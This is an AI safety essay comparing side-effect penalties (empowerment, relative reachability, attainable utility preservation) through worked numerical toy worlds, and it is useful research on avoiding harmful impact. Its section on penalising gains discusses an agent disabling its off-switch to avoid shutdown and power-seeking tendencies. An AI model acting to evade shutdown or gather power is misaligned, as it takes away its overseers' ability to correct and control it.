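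Krakovna has answered the general form of this objection, which she calls the "chaotic world" problem. She accepts that in such a world every action, including doing nothing, is irreversible and leads to different states, but argues that an agent can still preserve options. If one of the goals is to have vases in the room, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, even though the exact states differ in every future. Her answer depends on the designers choosing goals that aren't dominated by irrelevant details such as the positions of air molecules. The clocked room supports this, because the vase goal works there and the random rewards do not.

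Describing the world in terms of large objects also fails to pick out the changes that matter. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that any measure of impact has to specify which changes matter to people.

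### Changing the description of the same room

Even without a clock, designers can describe the same room in more or less detail. Suppose that in the room with three vases, the state also records which of eight directions the first vase faces, and the agent can turn it. That vase can now be whole in eight ways or broken, so the room has 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 states. If all three vases are whole, breaking the first leaves 4 states reachable, while breaking either of the others leaves 18.

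| Measure | Breaking the vase with a recorded direction | Breaking either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in empowerment | 3.17 bits | 1 bit |
| Relative reachability | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Drop in average attainable utility | 0.173 | 0.026 |
| Average loss over one goal per vase | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The vases themselves haven't changed, but every measure is affected except the one with hand-chosen goals. The same effect can inflate trivial losses. If the state records the order of a deck of cards that the agent can arrange as it likes, tearing up the deck reduces empowerment by about 226 bits, given a long enough horizon, while losing a vase reduces it by 1 bit.

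Adding detail evenly has a different effect. A robot that can stop at any of 1,000 positions along a rail loses 1 bit of empowerment and half of its reachable positions if somebody blocks half the rail. Dividing the same rail into a million positions leaves both losses unchanged, but shrinks the drop in average attainable utility from 0.001 to 0.000001, because which half the robot can use matters less when there are more positions.

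*The Geometry of Empowerment* shows that empowerment sets a minimum on the average return an agent can earn by picking the best of its learned behaviours, provided the set of states is finite and the rewards are random and favour no state over another. The minimum is roughly half the empowerment, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). A state with more empowerment can still have a lower average return than one with less.

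With continuous states, even the minimum disappears, because an agent can have unlimited empowerment over positions so close together that no smooth reward function distinguishes them. For example, a rail one micrometre long with 1,000 distinguishable positions gives as many bits as a metre-long rail with the same number, but few goals depend on where the robot stops on the shorter rail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about influence over things that no candidate goal depends on. In their simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment and a measure based on achieving goals agreed on the best state about as often as a coin flip would.

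Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment on a grid with a box in the middle, varying whether the agent could push or see the box. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. When the agent could also see the box, empowerment was higher near it, because the agent could now distinguish outcomes that were already possible. Likewise, an agent that can't see vases would lose no empowerment by breaking them.

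Too much sensing causes the same failure. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent able to sense every action it has taken can distinguish every sequence of actions, so its empowerment is the same in every state. In the room with three vases, the agent has four actions, including waiting, and so 64 possible three-step sequences. If it records its attempts, and can still attempt to break a broken vase, its empowerment is 6 bits both before and after it breaks all three.

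The scores can also depend on how actions are encoded. With a one-step horizon, an agent that breaks one vase at a time can reach four states from the undamaged room, then three, two and one as the vases break. Its empowerment falls by 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit. If one action could break any combination of vases, each break would lower empowerment by 1 bit, even with a one-step horizon. Undiscounted reachability is the same under both encodings. For AUP, *Towards a New Impact Measure* shows that dividing actions into smaller ones can raise the total unscaled penalty but never lower it. For example, carrying a vase out of the room and back could count as one action with no net effect or as two actions, each with a penalty.

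### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *Reversible changes* that there is no one correct description of the world, so designers can't rely on one to avoid these choices. He imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket in on the way.

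How hard the same physical event is to undo depends on what people value about the water. If they care only about having roughly that amount, the robot can undo the event by refilling the bucket. If they need the exact balance of salts, perhaps for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of work. If the water is from a dead husband's last bath, nobody can undo it.

Suppose refilling the bucket takes 5 steps, restoring the salts takes 100, and recovering the original molecules is impossible. At γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.05 for a goal about the quantity of water, 0.63 for one about the salts, and 1 for one about the molecules. Weighting the three goals equally gives a penalty of 0.56, which is far too high for ordinary water and too low for the bathwater.

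In the comments on the post, Turner replied that the robot could walk around the bucket. He added that AUP "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility" and doesn't require anyone to think about molecules. Armstrong answered that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, or something like it. Almost every action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such harm would never act.

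In her reply, Krakovna distinguishes two kinds of weight. The weight on the whole penalty reflects how much the bucket matters compared with the task. If there is a fire at the other end of the pool, the designers can set this weight low so the robot takes the fast route. Weights on individual states or goals reflect how much the contents of the bucket matter in themselves. She thinks designers could infer some of these weights from how the world is when the robot starts, since people have already arranged it to suit themselves. Armstrong agreed that a penalty needs to reflect only part of what people value, because people with very different values can agree that an action has little impact.

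Michael Cohen, another commenter, argued that attainable utility preservation (AUP) might not need any information about human preferences. For most goals, he said, an agent that spills a useful mixture loses about as much as it would take to make the mixture again. AUP would then give more protection to mixtures that take more resources to replace. This is a reasonable answer for the industrial salts, because the resources needed to replace them are a physical fact. It doesn't help with the bathwater, which one person considers irreplaceable, because the bathwater is worthless for almost every goal.

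### What the designers have to supply

The three measures therefore require different kinds of judgement. For empowerment, the designers choose what the agent senses, how its actions are encoded and how far ahead to look. These choices determine whether losing a vase lowers empowerment by 0, 1 or 3 bits, even though they can look like engineering decisions. The designers also can't make one bit count more than another, except by removing something from the sensors.

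For relative reachability, the designers supply a description of the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback, and replacing the full list of states with a representative sample. They also define a version for large worlds in which reaching a similar state earns partial credit. In its undiscounted form, similarity-based reachability is

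R(x; y) = max over policies of the long-run value of E[exp(−δ(sₜ, y))]

where sₜ is the agent's state after t steps and δ is a distance chosen by the designers. If the closest replacement for a broken vase is at a distance of 0.1, reachability falls only to 0.90. A distance that ignores the clock makes the clock irrelevant. If every pair of different states is infinitely far apart, the formula gives ordinary reachability again. The judgement about what counts as the same has moved from the list of states to the distance, and *Towards a New Impact Measure* criticises relative reachability for needing both a sensible description of states and a perfect distance between them.

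For attainable utility, the designers supply the auxiliary goals. The post conjectures that a robot on a factory floor would move carefully if these goals were somewhat related to cleaning or stacking pallets. It also conjectures that random goals might be enough for a very capable agent, because most goals benefit from the same general resources. The example with a hundred vases gives reason to doubt that random goals would protect particular objects. Goals that each concern one aspect of the agent's observations do much better, but someone has to choose those aspects.

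Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. She wasn't certain that learning the necessary preferences would be easier than learning human values in general. She thought a separate penalty might still be worth having because people could inspect it more easily than a single learned reward.

### Are size and irreversibility the same thing?

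*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists sensitivity to an impact's size and sensitivity to its irreversibility as separate requirements, then says that under AUP the two are "one and the same".

Turner gives no argument for this remark, but an example elsewhere in the post fits it. Turning the planet into paperclips has a much higher impact than making one paperclip, because it would take a long time to undo and the energy used could never be recovered.

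AUP combines size and irreversibility into one number, so a large temporary loss can get almost the same penalty as a small permanent one. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for putting ten vases out of use for ten steps is 10 × 0.096 = 0.96 of a vase goal, and the penalty for permanently destroying one vase is 1.

The claim is half right in a stricter sense. Suppose the agent's attainable utility for some goal is lower than it would have been at the baseline, and the discount factor is close to 1. Then the agent can't be certain of returning to the baseline. If it could, it would go back and pursue the goal from there, losing only a little time. So a lasting loss of attainable utility always involves something the agent can't reliably undo.

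An irreversible action can have almost no effect on attainable utility. Breaking the first of a hundred vases is completely irreversible, yet it lowers average attainable utility by only about 10⁻³⁰, and by nothing if none of the goals concern vases. AUP also penalizes gains in attainable utility, even reversible ones. An agent that evades being switched off gets a large penalty, even if it could switch itself off a moment later.

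## What if a one-way step closes some options and opens others?

Breaking a vase only removes options, but many irreversible steps also seem to add some. A robot that welds two steel bars into a bracket can no longer use the bars separately, but it now has a bracket. The measures differ in whether they count the bracket as a new option, and in whether a new option can make up for a lost one.

### Why a step cannot add to eventual reach

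In a world whose rules stay the same, the bracket was already an option before the robot started, because welding was one of its available actions. Likewise, before an agent goes through a one-way door, it can already reach everything it could reach afterward, because it can choose to go through.

Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability one step at a time, and their formula makes the point exact. Without discounting, for any state y other than the present state x,

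R(x; y) = max over actions a of Σ over states z of p(z | x, a) × R(z; y)

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. The reachability of y from x is already the maximum over all actions, so no action can raise it on average. The reachability of the present state x starts at 1, the highest possible value. A lucky outcome can still raise the reachability of other states. For example, trying the lock that either opens or jams changes the reachability of the room behind it from 0.5 to either 1 or 0.

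A one-way step can appear to open an option only if the measure covers a limited number of future time steps, discounts delay, or compares the step with a default in which the option would have closed.

### A door that stays open

Suppose a hub has three side rooms, and the agent can walk freely between them and the hub. A fourth door leads to a wing of eight places. Inside the wing, the agent can stay put or move to any other place in one step, but it cannot go back out through the door. The world has 12 states, and the door stays open as long as the agent remains outside.

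As with the earlier sealed wing, the empowerment result depends on the horizon. Over one step, empowerment is 2.32 bits at the hub, which has five possible outcomes, and 3 bits inside the wing, so it favours going through. Over two steps, any of the 12 states can be reached from the hub, which raises its empowerment to 3.58 bits. The wing still has 3 bits, so empowerment now favours staying out.

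Undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/12, because the hub and the three side rooms can no longer be reached. What the other eight places contain doesn't affect the penalty. Using the absolute difference instead of the truncated one gives the same result, because no state has become easier to reach.

Discounting makes reachability appear to rise slightly when the agent goes through. At γ = 0.9, the reachability of the first place in the wing rises from 0.9 to 1, and that of the other seven rises from 0.81 to 0.9. The truncated penalty is 0.31 and the absolute penalty is 0.37. They differ only because the agent is now one step closer to these eight places, and the difference disappears as γ approaches 1.

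Whether the step raises or lowers average attainable utility depends on the discount factor γ. With γ close to 1, the average falls from 12/13 in the hub to 8/9 in the wing, a loss of 0.034. At γ = 0.9 the loss is only 0.011, and below about 0.84 it becomes a gain, because a lower γ puts more weight on the next few steps, where the wing offers more choice. A low discount factor therefore produces the same mistake as a short horizon.

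### A gate that is about to close

Suppose waiting also closes options. The agent stands at a gate between two sides with four places each, and the gate is about to shut for good. The agent will be confined to the near side if it waits and to the far side if it steps through. On either side, it can stay put or move to any other place on that side in one step. The baseline is the result of waiting, so the far side counts as a gain.

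Empowerment is 2 bits on both sides, so its change is zero. Average attainable utility is 4/5 on both sides, so its change is also zero. Individual goals still gain or lose. For one random reward function, let N be the best reward on the near side and F the best on the far side. The larger of the two is simply the best of eight independent draws, which averages 8/9. The average loss from stepping through is therefore

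E[max(N − F, 0)] = E[max(N, F)] − E[F] = 8/9 − 4/5 ≈ 0.089

By symmetry, the average gain equals the average loss, so the mean absolute change is about 0.178. The relative reachability penalty is 0.5 because four of the eight places can no longer be reached.

If the far side has eight places, the best of all twelve draws averages 12/13. The average loss is 12/13 − 8/9, or 0.034, and the average gain is 12/13 − 4/5, or 0.123. The absolute change is their sum, 0.157, and the net gain is their difference, 0.089. The table also includes a far side with 1,000 places. The table's reachability rows use no discounting, and its attainable-utility rows use a discount factor close to 1.

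| What the measure records when the agent steps through | 4 places beyond | 8 places beyond | 1,000 places beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in empowerment | 0 | +1 bit | +8 bits |
| Change in average attainable utility | 0 | +0.089 | +0.199 |
| Attainable utility per goal, losses only | 0.089 | 0.034 | 0.000004 |
| Attainable utility per goal, losses and gains | 0.178 | 0.157 | 0.199 |
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
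| Relative reachability, losses and gains | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, gains cancel losses, as they did for the walk to the kitchen. The other rows score each goal or state separately. An absolute penalty on attainable utility is larger for a step to a far side with 1,000 places than for an even exchange, although the agent could do better at almost every goal with those 1,000 places.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* justifies separate accounts of gains and losses on the grounds that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too. In the even exchange, that effect is as likely to be good as bad, because half of all goals lose an average of 0.178 and the other half gain the same amount. Net accounting scores this gamble as neutral, while separate accounts score it as a risk.

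### Equal numbers, different options

Krakovna and colleagues use an exchange of this kind to object to penalising drops in empowerment. A conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi towards its end. The agent takes the sushi off and puts a vase in its place, which destroys the vase. If whichever object survives can stand in any of four places, the figures are the same as for the gate with four places on each side. Empowerment does not drop, so the agent gets no penalty for destroying the vase, whereas relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. The objection applies equally to a penalty on average attainable utility.

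*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two meanings of "more options". In the strict sense, one state has more options than another if it offers at least everything the other offers. In the looser sense, it only has to offer a copy of the other's options under different labels. If the near side has four places and the far side has eight, the far side doesn't include any near-side place, but any four of its places form a relabelled copy of the near side.

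The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* rely on the looser sense. If state s contains a copy of the options of state s′, then for any beliefs about the reward, at least as many ways of shuffling those beliefs among the states give the higher average attainable utility to s as to s′. This holds at every discount factor γ below 1. With uniform random rewards and γ close to 1, the best place is on the larger far side for two thirds of all reward functions, so most agents with random goals would step through.

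Shuffling the rewards among places does no harm when nobody has a reason to prefer one place to another. But the vase was probably on a shelf because somebody wanted it there, and shuffling discards that evidence.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a more extreme exchange, in which an assistant can configure an interface in one of two ways. The first lets a person flip any of seven switches but blocks all four outcomes the person might want. The second freezes the switches but lets the person bring about one of the four outcomes. Over three steps, the first configuration allows 512 paths, or 9 bits, because the person has eight choices at each step, including flipping nothing. The second allows only 13 paths, or 3.70 bits, because the person can bring about one of four outcomes at any of three steps, or none. Counting only final states gives the same ranking, with 6 bits against 2.32. An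 assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the first configuration, which leaves the person unable to achieve any of their goals.

Empowerment and average attainable utility can also move in opposite directions when a step exchanges some options for others. *The Geometry of Empowerment* compares a state that leads reliably to either of two absorbing states with one that leads less reliably to any of three. Suppose that from the second state, the agent reaches its target 80% of the time and otherwise ends in one of the other two with equal probability. Exchanging the first state for the second lowers empowerment from 1 bit to 0.66 bits because the agent has less control over the outcome. It raises average attainable utility slightly, from 0.667 to 0.675, because a third destination gives the agent a better chance of finding a high reward.

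### Should a penalty count gains as well?

In the post that introduced AUP, Alexander Turner distinguishes two ways an action can differ from doing nothing. It can use up opportunities, as entering a trap does, or acquire means that are useful for almost any goal, such as money or control over other machines. A truncated penalty covers only the loss of opportunities.

Turner gives a numerical example of an agent that evades being switched off. The agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it stays on and 0 otherwise, and it thinks there is a 95% chance that a person is about to switch it off. Disabling the switch then incurs an absolute penalty of 0.95 but a truncated penalty of zero, because this one-way step closes none of the agent's options.

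Turner also proves a theorem called "no free attainable utility" for all computable goals that score the agent's history of actions and observations from 0 to 1. If an action changes the attainable utility of the agent's own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes the attainable utility of at least one other goal. This is because an action that makes the agent's own goal more attainable must make some observation that scores highly for that goal more likely. Any other goal that scores this observation highly also becomes more attainable.

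The theorem guarantees less than its name suggests. It shows that an agent can't advance its own goal without some penalty if the auxiliary set contains every computable goal. With the small sets that designers can use in practice, an agent might avoid the penalty altogether. The proof relies on a second goal, made by halving every score in the agent's own goal. Any action that changes the attainable utility of one changes that of the other in the same direction, so the theorem doesn't show that a gain for one goal means a loss for another.

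In another of Turner's examples, an agent stands next to a bucket of red paint and above a closet that it can enter but never leave. Its task is to get the floor painted, which it does by knocking over the bucket. There are four equally weighted auxiliary goals: floor painted, floor unpainted, agent in the closet and agent outside it. Painting makes only "floor unpainted" unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet makes both "floor painted" and "agent outside" unattainable, so the penalty is 1/2. Entering doesn't make "agent in the closet" more attainable, because the agent could already have gone in.

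This early version of AUP divides each penalty by the impact of a small reference action, which Turner sets at 0.5. Painting then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, entering the closet scores 0 − 1 = −1 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the floor and stops. If the state records only whether the floor is painted and where the agent is, the other measures also rank painting above entering the closet. Relative reachability gives painting a penalty of 2/4 and entering a penalty of 3/4, and two-step empowerment drops by 1 bit after painting and 2 bits after entering.

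Penalising gains also discourages useful changes. Suppose an agent is in a hall with eight places, and a falling shutter will confine it to one of them unless it moves clear at once. Moving clear keeps all eight places available and makes no goal harder to achieve. Compared with waiting, it raises average attainable utility from 1/2 to 8/9, so the raw penalty, which is the absolute difference, is 0.39. AUP then divides this by the attainable utility of doing nothing, which gives 0.78. If there were no shutter and the agent deliberately locked itself into one place, the raw penalty would again be 0.39 but the scaled penalty would be only 0.44, so scaled AUP penalises avoiding the trap more than entering it.

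Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed AUP with Turner online, expected this problem to be widespread. He guessed that AUP would block most interesting plans, useful and catastrophic alike, and that weakening the penalty enough to allow the useful ones would also allow catastrophic ones. The shutter and off-switch cases support part of his worry. In both, the agent prevents a loss of its own options, and the formula does not distinguish the harmless act from the one that defeats human control.

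Shah also observed that AUP penalizes ordinary irreversible acts, such as painting a wall, much less than relative reachability does, because goals usually concern particular aspects of a state. Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten places and has one chance to paint a white wall permanently yellow. Painting makes the ten states with a white wall unreachable, out of 20 in total, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. Now give AUP twelve auxiliary goals, one for each place, one for a white wall and one for a yellow wall. Painting changes the robot's ability to achieve only the last two, so the mean absolute change is 2/12, or about 0.17. Because AUP penalizes such acts less, a larger share of its total penalty falls on gains in power. Shah added that designers could get a similar benefit from relative reachability by describing states through a few chosen features.

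A later method neither penalises gains nor lets them compensate for losses. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to complete a possible next task, such as reaching a randomly chosen state. In the simple form of this reward, an agent at the gate could complete 4 of the 12 tasks after waiting and 8 after stepping through to the larger side, so the reward favours stepping through. The full method counts a task only if an agent that had followed the default could also complete it. Waiting then still scores 4/12, but stepping through scores 0, because an agent on either side cannot reach the other. Without randomness, the full method creates the same incentives as truncated relative reachability.

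### When is an exchange worth making?

None of these penalties determines whether the agent should go through the door. Economists approach such decisions using quasi-option value, the expected benefit of delaying an irreversible decision until more information arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed this approach for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a government can clear for farming now, clear later or preserve.

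Suppose farming is worth 60 in the first period and 70 in the second. The standing forest is worth 10 in the first period and either 200 or 20 in the second, with equal probability, depending on whether researchers find valuable species there. Clearing now is worth 130. A commitment to preserve the forest is worth 10 + 110 = 120, so a government that had to commit itself today would clear it. If it can wait and learn the forest's value first, it will keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth

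10 + 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 70 = 145

The quasi-option value is 145 − 130 = 15, and clearing immediately is right only if it is worth more than 145. Without new information, waiting would be worth no more than preservation, and the government should clear the forest now. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land. If people could learn the forest's value only by starting to clear it, learning would no longer be a reason to wait.

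The example also shows why delay differs from prohibition. Preserving the forest forever is worth 25 less than waiting, because it rules out clearing even after the bad news. A penalty that stays just as high after the designers have learned what they want has a similar drawback.

The same reasoning applies to the hub with the door that stays open. Suppose the true reward is random and the agent will learn it after one more step. With γ close to 1, going through now is worth 8/9, staying outside permanently is worth 4/5, and waiting to choose is worth 12/13. The quasi-option value is 12/13 − 8/9, or 0.034, which equals the truncated loss in attainable utility, averaged over goals. This penalty therefore measures the value lost by committing too early, and the agent should go through now only if doing so brings some other benefit worth more than that. Relative reachability's penalty of 0.33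 has no such interpretation.

Waiting at the closing gate doesn't preserve the choice, so the agent has to compare 4/5 on the near side with 8/9 on the larger far side. If random rewards describe the goals fairly, it should step through. Net accounting favors crossing, but a penalty on losses still subtracts 0.034 for it, which would keep an agent with no other reason to cross on the lower-scoring near side. If the near side holds things that people have already chosen to keep, the random rewards undervalue it, and staying may be better.

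The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting for better science, but warming may also be irreversible, which favours acting now. The OECD also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered much less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly.

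## How do the verdicts differ when the trap is only probable?

Some traps don't always catch the agent, like a crust of sand that usually holds a rover's weight but occasionally gives way. Suppose an agent at a junction has to enter one of four rooms and can never leave it. Whichever room it heads for, the floor gives way with probability p and drops it into a cellar with no exit.

Without discounting, the reachability of each room falls from 1 to 1 − p. Average attainable utility falls from 4/5 to (1 − p) × 4/5 + p × 1/2, a loss of 0.3p, because the cellar scores 1/2 like any other absorbing state. Empowerment also falls in proportion to p. If the agent lands in a room, the result reveals which action it took, and if it lands in the cellar, the result reveals nothing. Engineers call this an erasure channel, because a message either arrives intact or visibly fails to arrive. With k rooms,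 its capacity is

(1 − p) × log₂ k

At p = 0.1, the agent at the junction therefore has 1.8 bits instead of 2.

So all three measures agree about a risk that every action shares. But empowerment falls less when the robot might land in the cellar than when it might land in the wrong room. With two rooms and a 10% chance of the cellar, it falls from 1 bit to 0.9. It was only 0.53 bits for the robot that ended up in the wrong room 10% of the time. Landing in the wrong room lowers empowerment more, even if the robot could walk back, because either action could then lead to either room.

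### When only one action is risky

Suppose there are two rooms. An agent that heads for the first always arrives, but one that heads for the second falls into the cellar with probability p. Falling now reveals which action the agent took, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit whatever the value of p. Even at p = 1, the agent can reach two distinguishable outcomes, the first room and the cellar.

A longer horizon partly corrects this if the rooms offer further choices. Suppose each room leads to four more places and the cellar leads nowhere. Two-step empowerment is then log₂(4 + 4^(1 − p)). It falls from 3 bits at p = 0 to 2.90 at p = 0.1 and 2.32 at p = 1.

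Average attainable utility falls by p(1 − p)/12, a loss that is largest at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 1. Certain entry into the cellar causes no loss because the cellar has its own random reward and so counts as a replacement for the second room. But the reachability of the second room falls steadily to zero as p rises to 1.

Now suppose the agent can either try for a room, with probability p of falling into the cellar, or jump into the cellar deliberately. An agent in the cellar may have jumped or fallen. This is a Z-channel, in which one message always arrives correctly and the other sometimes turns into it. Its capacity is

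log₂(1 + (1 − p) × p^(p/(1 − p)))

For small p, the loss in bits is much larger than p, at about 0.04 bits when p = 0.01 and 0.24 bits when p = 0.1.

| Where the risk lies | Empowerment lost at p = 0.01 | at p = 0.1 | at p = 0.5 | Average attainable utility lost at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions can end in the cellar | 0.01 bits | 0.1 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.017 |
| Only one action can | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
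| One action can, and the other always does | 0.04 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.017 |

In every row, the reachability of a room exposed to the risk falls by exactly p. Empowerment depends on whether an observer could work out which action the agent took from where the agent ended up.

Averaging over actions would make the measure more sensitive to traps. Jung and colleagues compare empowerment with a version that gives every action sequence the same probability. In their state next to a trap, the equal-probability version falls from two effective outcomes at one step to 1.14 at five, while empowerment stays at two. However, if 99 of 100 actions have the same result, the equal-probability version is close to zero bits, or about one effective outcome, even though the agent can choose between two.

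### Retrying and falling

The measures differ more sharply in how they score whether a failed attempt can be repeated. From a state S, an agent can either stay or try to reach a goal G, and each try succeeds half the time. In the recoverable world, a failed try leaves the agent at S. In the trap world, it moves the agent to a trap state T. Both G and T are absorbing. T also exists in the recoverable world, but the agent can't reach it from S.

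One-step empowerment is higher in the trap world than in the recoverable one. In the trap world, staying leaves the agent at S and trying takes it to G or T, so its final state always shows which action it took, and empowerment is 1 bit. In the recoverable world, empowerment is lower because a failed try does no damage and leaves the agent at S, just as staying would. This is a Z-channel with p = 1/2, whose capacity is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits.

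A longer horizon narrows this gap in endpoint empowerment but never reverses it. In the recoverable world, n tries all fail with probability 1/2ⁿ, so endpoint empowerment rises to 0.56 bits over two steps, 0.72 over three and 0.99 over ten. In the trap world, it stays at 1 bit. With the path version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, a longer horizon widens the gap. Each extra step adds one effective path in the trap world, because the agent can choose when to try, but only a quarter of a path in the recoverable world. Over ten steps, the trap world scores log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits and the recoverable world log₂ 3.5 = 1.81 bits.

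Undiscounted reachability of G favours the recoverable world, at 1 against 0.5, because the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. But averaging over all three states removes the difference:

- In the recoverable world, the reachabilities of S, G and T are 1, 1 and 0.
- In the trap world, they are 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

Both averages are 2/3. The tie holds for any chance of success strictly between 0 and 1, because T gains whatever probability G loses in the trap world. An attempt that succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise destroys the agent would give the same average as one the agent could safely repeat. At γ = 0.9, the average is slightly higher in the trap world, at 0.63 against 0.61, because retrying takes time. Giving T less weight than G breaks the undiscounted tie in favour of the recoverable world, but the designers then have to know which states are traps.

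Average attainable utility slightly favours the recoverable world. With γ close to 1, the agent there can secure whichever of S and G has the higher reward, so it scores 2/3, the expected maximum of two uniform draws. In the trap world, it has to choose between the reward of S, written s, and an even gamble between the rewards of G and T, written g and t. Let w = (g + t)/2. For a fixed w, the expected value of max(s, w) is (1 + w²)/2. The average of w² is 7/24, so the score is

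(1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48 ≈ 0.646

The difference is only 0.02 because T is as likely as G to have a high reward. If T's reward is always zero, the trap world scores 0.542 and the recoverable world still scores 0.667. Which world scores higher also depends on the discount factor γ. Discounting leaves the trap world's score at 0.646 but lowers the recoverable world's to 1/2 + 1/(6(2 − γ)). Below γ = 6/7, or about 0.86, the trap world has the higher average attainable utility.

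| Measure, taken at S | Recoverable world | Trap world |
|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Ten-step empowerment | 0.99 bits | 1 bit |
| Reachability of G | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reachability averaged over S, G and T | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Average attainable utility | 0.667 | 0.646 |
| The same, if T pays nothing | 0.667 | 0.542 |

### When the agent has to notice that it succeeded

An agent that fixes its actions in advance can still retry in this example, because extra tries after reaching G do nothing. But retrying doesn't help it when it has to stop after succeeding. Suppose G is a narrow ledge where the agent can wait, and one more try pushes it over the edge into T. An agent that watches the result can try until it reaches the ledge and then wait, which leaves it on the ledge after three steps with probability 7/8. A fixed sequence achieves at most 1/2, because one try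 ends on the ledge half the time and two tries a quarter of the time, when the first fails and the second succeeds.

Endpoint empowerment depends on whether the agent can react to outcomes. As the horizon grows, an agent that reacts can choose almost perfectly among S, the ledge and T, so its empowerment approaches log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With fixed action sequences, it approaches only log₂ 2.25, or 1.17 bits. Reachability and attainable utility already account for reactions, because both take the maximum over policies, which can respond to each outcome.

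*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives a larger example, in which a safe, narrow corridor leads to an open square with cells coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a state where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its current cell soon loses track of the colour and makes an unsafe move. Empowerment computed over fixed action sequences is low in the square and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximises it stays in the corridor. An agent that observes its cell before each move can cross the square safely, and its number of options grows with the square of the horizon.

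They also trained both kinds of agent in ordinary grids where random pushes followed each step. In a ten-by-ten grid with 20 steps, the agent that couldn't react had about 4.1 effective destinations, and the agent that could react had 15.1. In a larger grid divided into four rooms, the figures were 4.7 and 45.9. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the reactive form can never be lower than the fixed one. Some recent work, including *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), still uses fixed sequences, partly because they allow a tractable approximation.

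Empowerment computed over fixed action sequences therefore overstates danger that an attentive agent could avoid. But letting the agent react doesn't correct the ranking of the trap and recoverable worlds, because an observer still can't distinguish a harmless failure from no attempt.

### Averaging before or after taking the difference

A penalty also has to combine the possible outcomes of a random action. AUP takes the difference between averages, because each of its Q-values is an average over possible outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues instead apply their penalty to the state the agent actually reaches, so an agent that plans ahead takes the difference for each outcome and then averages the penalties.

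When an action might either create or destroy options, the penalty can depend on whether outcomes are averaged before or after measuring the change. Suppose an agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal is proportional to its fuel, and it can bet all of it at even odds, ending up with either double or nothing. If its attainable utility before the bet is V and γ is close to 1, its expected attainable utility after betting is still V, so AUP gives no penalty. If a penalty on the state reached uses the absolute difference, it is V whether the agent wins or loses. If it counts only losses, it is V after losing and zero after winning, or V/2 on average.

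An agent could make five such bets in a row without any AUP penalty. It would finish with 32 times its original fuel in one run out of 32 and with nothing in the other 31. The penalty stays at zero because the rare gain exactly balances the likely loss of all its fuel.

The result depends on using goals for which more fuel is always better. If the agent already has enough fuel for each goal, winning adds nothing and the bet halves expected attainable utility, which AUP penalises. AUP also tends to penalise the bet under random rewards between 0 and 1 when attainable utility is already close to its maximum of 1 per step, because winning can add little.

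As with averaging over goals, taking the differences before averaging always gives a penalty at least as large as taking them afterwards, so applying the penalty to the outcome is the more cautious choice. But it also penalises chance movements between states that are equally good overall but suit different goals. If the baseline is random too, some of the penalty may reflect chance rather than the agent's actions.

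Designers can apply relative reachability either to the expected reachabilities after an action or to the actual outcome. Turner and colleagues describe the first version, which compares each state's initial reachability with its expected reachability after the agent acts. In the trap world, with staying at S as the baseline, a try lowers the expected reachability of S from 1 to 0 and leaves that of G and T at 0.5, so the penalty is 1/3. If the penalty applies to the outcome, it is 1/2 whether the agent lands in G or T, because either way the agent has lost S and its chance of reaching the other absorbing state. In the recoverable world, both versions give 1/6 for each try. Relative reachability therefore penalises a try from S more in the trap world, even though the average reachabilities at S are the same in both worlds.

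Krakovna and colleagues' code assumes a deterministic environment, so the choice does not arise. It learns reachability by recording the shortest paths the agent has seen. In the trap world, after one success and one failure, the code would record both G and T as fully reachable from S, as though the agent could choose between them.

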